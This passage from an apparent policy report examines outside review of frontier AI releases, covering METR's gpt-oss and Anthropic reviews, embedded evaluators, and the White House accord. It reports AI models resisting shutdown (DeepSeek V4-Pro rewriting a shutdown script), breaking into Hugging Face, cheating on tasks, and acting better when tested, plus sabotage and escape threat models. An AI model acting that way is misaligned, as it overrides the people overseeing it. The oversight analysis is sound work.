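
A deadline of under three weeks keeps recommendations practical, but it favours small fixes to the existing plan. For example, OpenAI defines High biological capability by how much a model helps novices, so the most direct test would be a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model. Nobody could design and run such a trial in that time.

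The threat model also limited the review, because OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than its imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result, which others then develop further. Such a company might unintentionally make the model more dangerous.

METR said that it made no overall assessment of the model's capabilities and did not "evaluate the merits of releasing its weights." Judging the merits would have required weighing the benefits of release too, which can be substantial. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.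 No outside reviewer of gpt-oss published a judgment on whether such benefits justified the risk.

### Seventeen recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. They went to OpenAI's researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group. METR's tally of what happened to them is as follows ("elicitation" means getting a model to show its full ability):

| Subject | Recommended | Implemented | High-urgency | High-urgency implemented |
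|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 (partly addressed) |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

According to METR, OpenAI indicated that it had incorporated nine of the 17, one more than in this tally. The most likely source of the difference is a request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI listed as implemented but METR counted as only partly addressed.

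The model card gives only combined totals for the reviewers. OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked high-urgency. These totals don't fully match METR's figures, because subtracting METR's share leaves the other reviewers with five recommendations, six of them high-urgency, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions.

Some of the changes were substantial. METR was especially concerned with ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must find errors in published laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so the claim that o3 was below High, and therefore that gpt-oss was too, depended heavily on it. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was sound and to train the model on similar material, so that a low score would reflect a real limit on the model's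 ability.

OpenAI did both. It corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' scores, then ran every model again. It also created a new test from laboratory procedures that scientists had used but never put online. Every model, including o3, scored below 36.4%, the cutoff for the top fifth of human experts. This gave OpenAI a second piece of evidence for its conclusion.

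OpenAI rejected three high-urgency recommendations, none of them among METR's six. One reviewer wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test supplied the same evidence. Another recommendation was to let the model make several attempts on every test and pick the best, but OpenAI expected little gain from this. The third was to measure whether an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI said its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little about malicious ones. Publishing these reasons was good practice because outsiders can now judge them.

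### An unpublished threshold

METR wanted OpenAI to state clearly what results would make a model High, for instance which expert baselines it would have to beat, and why. It wasn't asking to approve these criteria. This was the recommendation that METR counted as partly addressed, and it concerned the most important threshold in the exercise.

OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means writing down in advance which result will count as a failure, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the scores. OpenAI did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

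The two answers are compatible, because a company can fix a score in advance and still consider other evidence before it decides. There are also sensible reasons not to rely on a score alone, and METR accepts that fixed thresholds become awkward when better tests arrive. As a compromise, it suggested that the developer could update its thresholds but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins.

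Confidentiality is a poor reason for refusing even that, because METR had already signed a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had shown it unpublished research. Without the thresholds, METR could help OpenAI measure the model more accurately, but it could not check whether the measurement supported the conclusion. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far the retrained gpt-oss fell short of High.

Under the nondisclosure agreement, METR also had to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. It disclosed one material edit made as a result. METR's discussion of OpenAI's response on the criteria for High had originally referred to differences between the published paper and the earlier draft. OpenAI regards the contents of such drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR states that its conclusions did not change.

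A company may reasonably want to keep drafts private, and researchers might share less if every change could become news. But the deleted passage dealt with the one high-urgency point still in dispute. Readers know that something about this point changed between the draft and the final paper only because METR chose to mention the edit, and they don't know what the change was.

Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors must obtain written approval before publishing, and the terms of the agreement are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews assessors' work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review is more troubling because the company has the final say if it and an assessor disagree about what is accurate. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later gave some embedded assessors more freedom to publish.

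### Does each release make the next one easier?

OpenAI thought the release was acceptable because even an attacker's version of gpt-oss stayed below High and because the model added little to what other open models offered. The second reason is strong, since attackers could already download DeepSeek R1, and withholding gpt-oss would have denied researchers and small companies a useful model.

But models with similar test scores may not be equally dangerous. Wallace and colleagues concede that models may differ in how easily people can run or retrain them and in how often they make things up. A model that fits on a laptop may reach more people than a slightly better one that needs a rack of servers.

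The baseline also changed during the process. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss on biology. This strengthened the case for release within weeks, although gpt-oss itself had become no safer.

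The ratchet objection to marginal risk is that it limits how much each release can add but not the total. Suppose developers treat a release as acceptable if it scores no more than four points above the best open model. Each release can raise the best score by up to four points, and the next developer measures from there. After ten releases, the best open model may score 40 points higher than at the start, even if every developer applied the rule honestly.

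Wallace and colleagues raise the same objection themselves. They warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical levels of risk without any clear jump, and they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. An absolute ceiling stops this gradual rise, because a model that crosses it fails no matter how many rivals have already crossed it. OpenAI applied such a ceiling, its High threshold, to gpt-oss, so the objection does not defeat its decision. But outsiders could not see that threshold. They could check the comparison with other open models, since anyone can download and test those, but they could not check whether gpt-oss stayed below the ceiling.

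A marginal-risk test also depends on how carefully other developers decide what to release. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years and found published safety results for only 3.6%, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. A company may have tested a model without publishing the results, but a developer that uses such models as its baseline may be relying on release decisions that no public evidence supports.

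The ceiling matters more now than in 2025 because a developer can no longer assume that its open model is too weak to do serious damage. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

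### Open-weight decisions in 2026

Some developers have since brought in outsiders earlier and let them test the model itself. Thinking Machines, an American company, published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. According to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), four organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI tested for general misuse and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage by the model. Thinking Machines also ran its own worst-case retraining study.

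It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It called such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether features such as easy customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use, which addresses one weakness of comparing scores. But the main question was still how much risk Inkling would add to that of existing models, and the company itself made the decision.

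Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, where DeepSeek published its first policy on these decisions on December 3, 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes separate approvals for online services and for open weights, so a model that passes the first may fail the second. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect its online service. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assigns each model a level in each area:

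- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest existing open model. DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedures.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open model but remains below the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must compare its risks with "red lines", apply safeguards, consider a phased release and obtain approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless its analysis finds a safety margin below the red lines.

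The red lines are absolute limits, but a model's level depends on what rivals have already published. If a rival publishes a stronger model, a model that would have been L2 can drop to L1, where the red-line analysis is no longer mandatory. The ratchet could therefore operate within the rules. DeepSeek has partly anticipated this. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, it will record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, and will not go ahead if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

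DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee invites outside experts when it considers this necessary. Outsiders have no vote, but DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases, which is a useful internal check.

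DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to evaluate its V4-Pro model, and the results appeared in November. In 40% of test runs without the online filters, the relevant condition for an open release, the model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. With the filters on, it did so in 12% of runs.

No rule requires all developers to get outside approval before they publish weights. China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American developers limited protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security.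 In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, but only after independent risk evaluations. The schedule would commit companies to releases they cannot reverse.

For now, outsiders depend on what each developer chooses to disclose. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release that summarizes test results and gives its reasons for publishing. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not commit to publishing the full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models. An outside expert could therefore learn that DeepSeek had found its safety margin sufficient, but not how wide the margin was. METR was in a similar position with OpenAI, since it learned that the company had thresholds but not what they were.

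## Anthropic's risk reports and evaluators working inside companies

In August 2025, the month OpenAI published gpt-oss, METR began a broader review at Anthropic. OpenAI had wanted help with one set of tests, whereas Anthropic gave METR its full argument that two of its models posed little risk and asked METR to comment publicly on whether the argument was sound. Fourteen months later, METR staff had desks in Anthropic's offices. They had gained far more information and more freedom to publish, but still had no say over which models Anthropic releases.

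### The first risk report

The document was a pilot report on "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic's customers were already using. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model quietly weakening safety research, copying itself out of the company's control or distorting decisions inside a government. It argued that each added very little risk because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not consistently hide its reasoning while doing them and probably had no lasting dangerous goals.

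According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the full, unredacted report, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. It also allowed them to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

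METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions that its own conclusions would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would conceal a dangerous ability. Another was that METR knew about every unusual feature that might make the model more capable. Anthropic had to confirm each assumption or explain why it could not.

The weakness of a checklist is that the company answers questions about itself. METR therefore asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a weak check, but the method is promising because a company that gave false answers would have to trust every employee METR might interview not to contradict them.

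METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working through a task. Such pressure makes the notes less trustworthy as evidence of what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. On other points, METR had to take Anthropic's word. For example, it could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

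METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but had doubts, mainly about the tests of the model's intentions. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out. A draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had improved its report. METR also found the redactions reasonable. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to Anthropic before publication, but Anthropic did not change it.

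### How weeks of public use became evidence

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR officially began its review on February 11, 2026, the day after Anthropic published the report. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, which allowed METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the first version because it describes the report as METR originally received it.

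In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting arguments weaker than Anthropic had presented them. For instance, it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. The assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour, so it might have missed other things too. METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its tasks, compared with five for the model's predecessor, although it had not tested the two in the same way.

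They also objected to the evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an AI researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three employees said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that people might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer the second time.

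In May, METR reviewed the part of a later Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research. It discussed the survey again, having now seen the questions. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an answer from someone who put the chance at 40% counted as evidence of low risk. Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and introduction, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. METR (2026) pointed out that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with them.

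METR accepted the conclusions of both reports partly because no serious problems had been reported since the release. In March it wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

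This is a sensible way to estimate the risk of a model that people already use. If Opus 4.6 could do a scientist's job, some of its many users would probably have noticed. But it comes too late to check a release decision, because the company gets this evidence only by releasing the model. On launch day METR would have had much weaker evidence. It says it would then have asked for a lot more information, and might have rated some of the problems as critical if Anthropic had not supplied it. A few weeks of use without reported problems are also weaker evidence against rare or well-hidden sabotage than against a striking new ability that users would notice.

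In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication altogether, which METR described as a feature of the pilot that it wanted to end. METR was free to say that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the only change it obtained was in March, when METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

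In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR tied its review to a period rather than a model launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents that the four companies were using internally over one month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. This kind of review can cover models that the public has never seen, which a review tied to a launch report may not, but it doesn't produce a verdict on any particular release.

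### Reviewing the risk of chemical and biological weapons

None of METR's reviews of Anthropic covers misuse by people, although the Opus 4.6 sabotage report disclosed a finding about it. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had in some tests knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low, but that does not settle whether Anthropic should have accepted the misuse risk. In May, METR stated that it had not reviewed the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons and lacked the relevant expertise.

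SecureBio, which also tested gpt-oss, has taken on that work. It published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and, by October 2026, was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the next, which Anthropic had published in August. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's evidence on a later model, argues that outside assessors should at least be able to see all the unpublished data behind the company's finding, ask follow-up questions and publish their own conclusion about the risk, and it cites SecureBio's review as an example. METR did something similar with the sabotage reports.

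A review of misuse risk has to cover a model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so public safety depends on those safeguards. A reviewer needs to find out whether the filters are running, who is exempt from them and how quickly the company fixes jailbreaks. Anthropic discusses the availability and repair of highly effective jailbreaks in its risk reporting, and treats the production of entirely new weapons as a separate threat.

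The August report shows why operational records matter. It disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations for about eleven months. Most coverage passed over this, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to it. Testing the model could not have revealed the lapse, because it concerned how Anthropic ran its service. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, and an outside reviewer's job is to find out whether there are similar lapses that the company has missed or left out.

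SecureBio works under tighter terms than METR now does, since it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Caution is easier to justify here than with sabotage, because a detailed account of gaps in biological safeguards could help an attacker. But a right to remove dangerous details would address that risk without letting the company hold back criticism, as a right to approve the whole review does. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

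Independence is harder in such a small field. Anthropic uses a virology test that SecureBio designed, so SecureBio may judge evidence from its own test. This is probably better than giving the work to someone who doesn't understand the test, but readers of the review ought to know about the overlap.

Anthropic let outsiders examine a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5.1 for some dangers, including those of a model acting autonomously. It disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The critique of its evidence calls this "highly concerning", even though it agrees that the model probably could not replace the specialists needed to design a new weapon. Anthropic's own finding relied heavily on the judgment of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. A second opinion would be most useful when the evidence is subjective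 and comes from so few people.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

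The six evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it aims to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team separate from the rest of its staff, and even researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six have seen.

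The bigger change is that Anthropic can no longer veto what METR writes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only within narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, which it did not have when it could block a whole review.

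Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | Evaluators need Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may dispute publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. So Anthropic currently gives the most access and freedom to evaluators who study what its models might do on their own, and the least to those who study how criminals or terrorists might use them.

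Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which does not choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR. A regulator can also order a bank to change course, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

Even so, the arrangement could solve the timing problem of the earlier reviews. Evaluators with near-employee access can follow a model through training and testing, so they could form a view before Anthropic releases it. The published terms do not require Anthropic to wait for that view.

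### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI let evaluators onto its premises before Anthropic did, but on narrower terms. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

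The two nonprofits also investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the records and received a more complete set only on the last visit.

Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", as Amodei had. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with the staff responsible. Their assignments differ a good deal:

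- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether it would notice. Apollo will publish two reports.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have agreed only in principle on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
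- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI said the first assessments would concentrate on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. None of these assignments is mainly about misuse by customers, and they are not closely tied to decisions to release models. The closest is a follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, in which OpenAI intends to share how test results inform those decisions.

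Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours, but they also make it hard for a worried employee to get a concern into the report without the company's help.

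Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

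Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the footnote is OpenAI's own. The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but pointed out that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

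OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, and the work could still be valuable, but assessors do not have the same access as employees.

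### Who decides what evaluators may publish

The companies did not arrive at these terms easily. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence days later. Yet as late as October 5, both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and preventing an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

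By October 8 Anthropic's position had apparently softened, and a week later it announced the terms for METR. Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it already knew would decide their own methods and conclusions, but it would still approve new evaluators' reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

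Companies reasonably fear leaks, but reviewers often need the information that companies most want to protect. For example, details of how Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 were directly relevant to whether the model's good behaviour in tests was meaningful. If a reviewer publicly complains that a redaction is excessive, readers learn that someone informed thinks the missing information matters, but not what it is.

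An evaluator's independence also depends on more than its formal rights. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by the findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that some of their choices in writing and redacting the report reflected a worry that a harsher approach might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. No contract required this caution, but evaluators that depend on being invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

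Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Retaliation is also a practical concern for employees. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

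Payment raises a similar concern. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an organisation whose work is studying frontier models will always depend on the few companies that have them. Companies in other industries also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those auditors work to standards the client did not write, and they can lose their licences. AI evaluators do not yet have equivalent standards or licences. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman and sells AI assurance services, has asked who audits the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

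A handful of people may also be too few to keep up. The Hugging Face investigation involved so much material that the researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered clearly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Both companies say they are bringing in more evaluators. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face. More staff would help, but incomplete records hindered the Hugging Face investigation at least as much as a shortage of people.

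### How much assurance this provides

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that can be used to compare such arrangements. The levels describe how much confidence outsiders can place in an audit. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive them.

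METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports rank near the bottom of this scale because they were short, covered one model and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied. OpenAI's agreements do not rank much higher, because each has a narrow subject and most are short. Apollo gets deeper access than METR had in those reviews, but OpenAI controls which employees Apollo can approach freely.

METR's position inside Anthropic is a clear improvement because the team can look for things Anthropic did not think to mention and compare the company's statements with its internal records. The arrangement still falls well short of the top level because Anthropic decides which information is off limits, and an evaluator who depends on Anthropic's systems and the goodwill of its staff would have trouble detecting a determined attempt to mislead.

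### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. It turned outside assessment from something two companies had promised into a shared commitment. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

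- **Internal controls:** Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and ensures that its models don't break into systems.
- **An internal team:** The team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator:** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
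- **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from all of the above and make sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of checking compliance, names no auditors and sets no standards for their work. The article also describes an advantage of this approach, since detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete, while the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls is familiar from other industries. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards themselves.

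The government later added deadlines. According to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls that the auditors will check are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. OpenAI has already said that its four November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which suggests that a company may need to change little to comply.

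Under the accord, auditors are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This wording matters most for release decisions, because controls can work as intended even when a model's remaining risk is unacceptable. A company's classifiers could block everything they are meant to block, and its staff could investigate every alert, but its executives could still release a model whose remaining risk was far too high. An auditor who examined only the controls would have no reason to object. The accord also would not have required anyone outside OpenAI to judge whether GPT-6.1 Astra was fit for release, since the tests that exposed its faults had worked.

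The January standards could close part of this gap by treating release approval as a control. An auditor could then check that the right people had seen all the evidence and approved the model before its launch. The company would still decide how much risk the public should bear.

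## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: selected partners, public release and a government order

The September 2026 accord left every release decision with the companies that signed it, including Anthropic. Three months earlier, on June 12, the US government had overruled Anthropic by barring all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days before. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30.

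The dispute originated in April, when Anthropic judged an earlier Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly but safe enough to share with about 50 organisations it chose.

### Who could use Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic reported in its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

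Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely, and wanted defenders to fix as many software flaws as possible first. It gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The independent developer Willison (2026) backed the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

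*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic consulted US security agencies when choosing the 40 or so additional partner organisations. Anthropic also suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects of this kind.

In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House objected, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, was among the officials who believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors (The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*). The government was already a customer, since the National Security Agency (NSA) used the model.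 Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new partners with officials, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported.

On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This expansion was about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed. Many of the new partners worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

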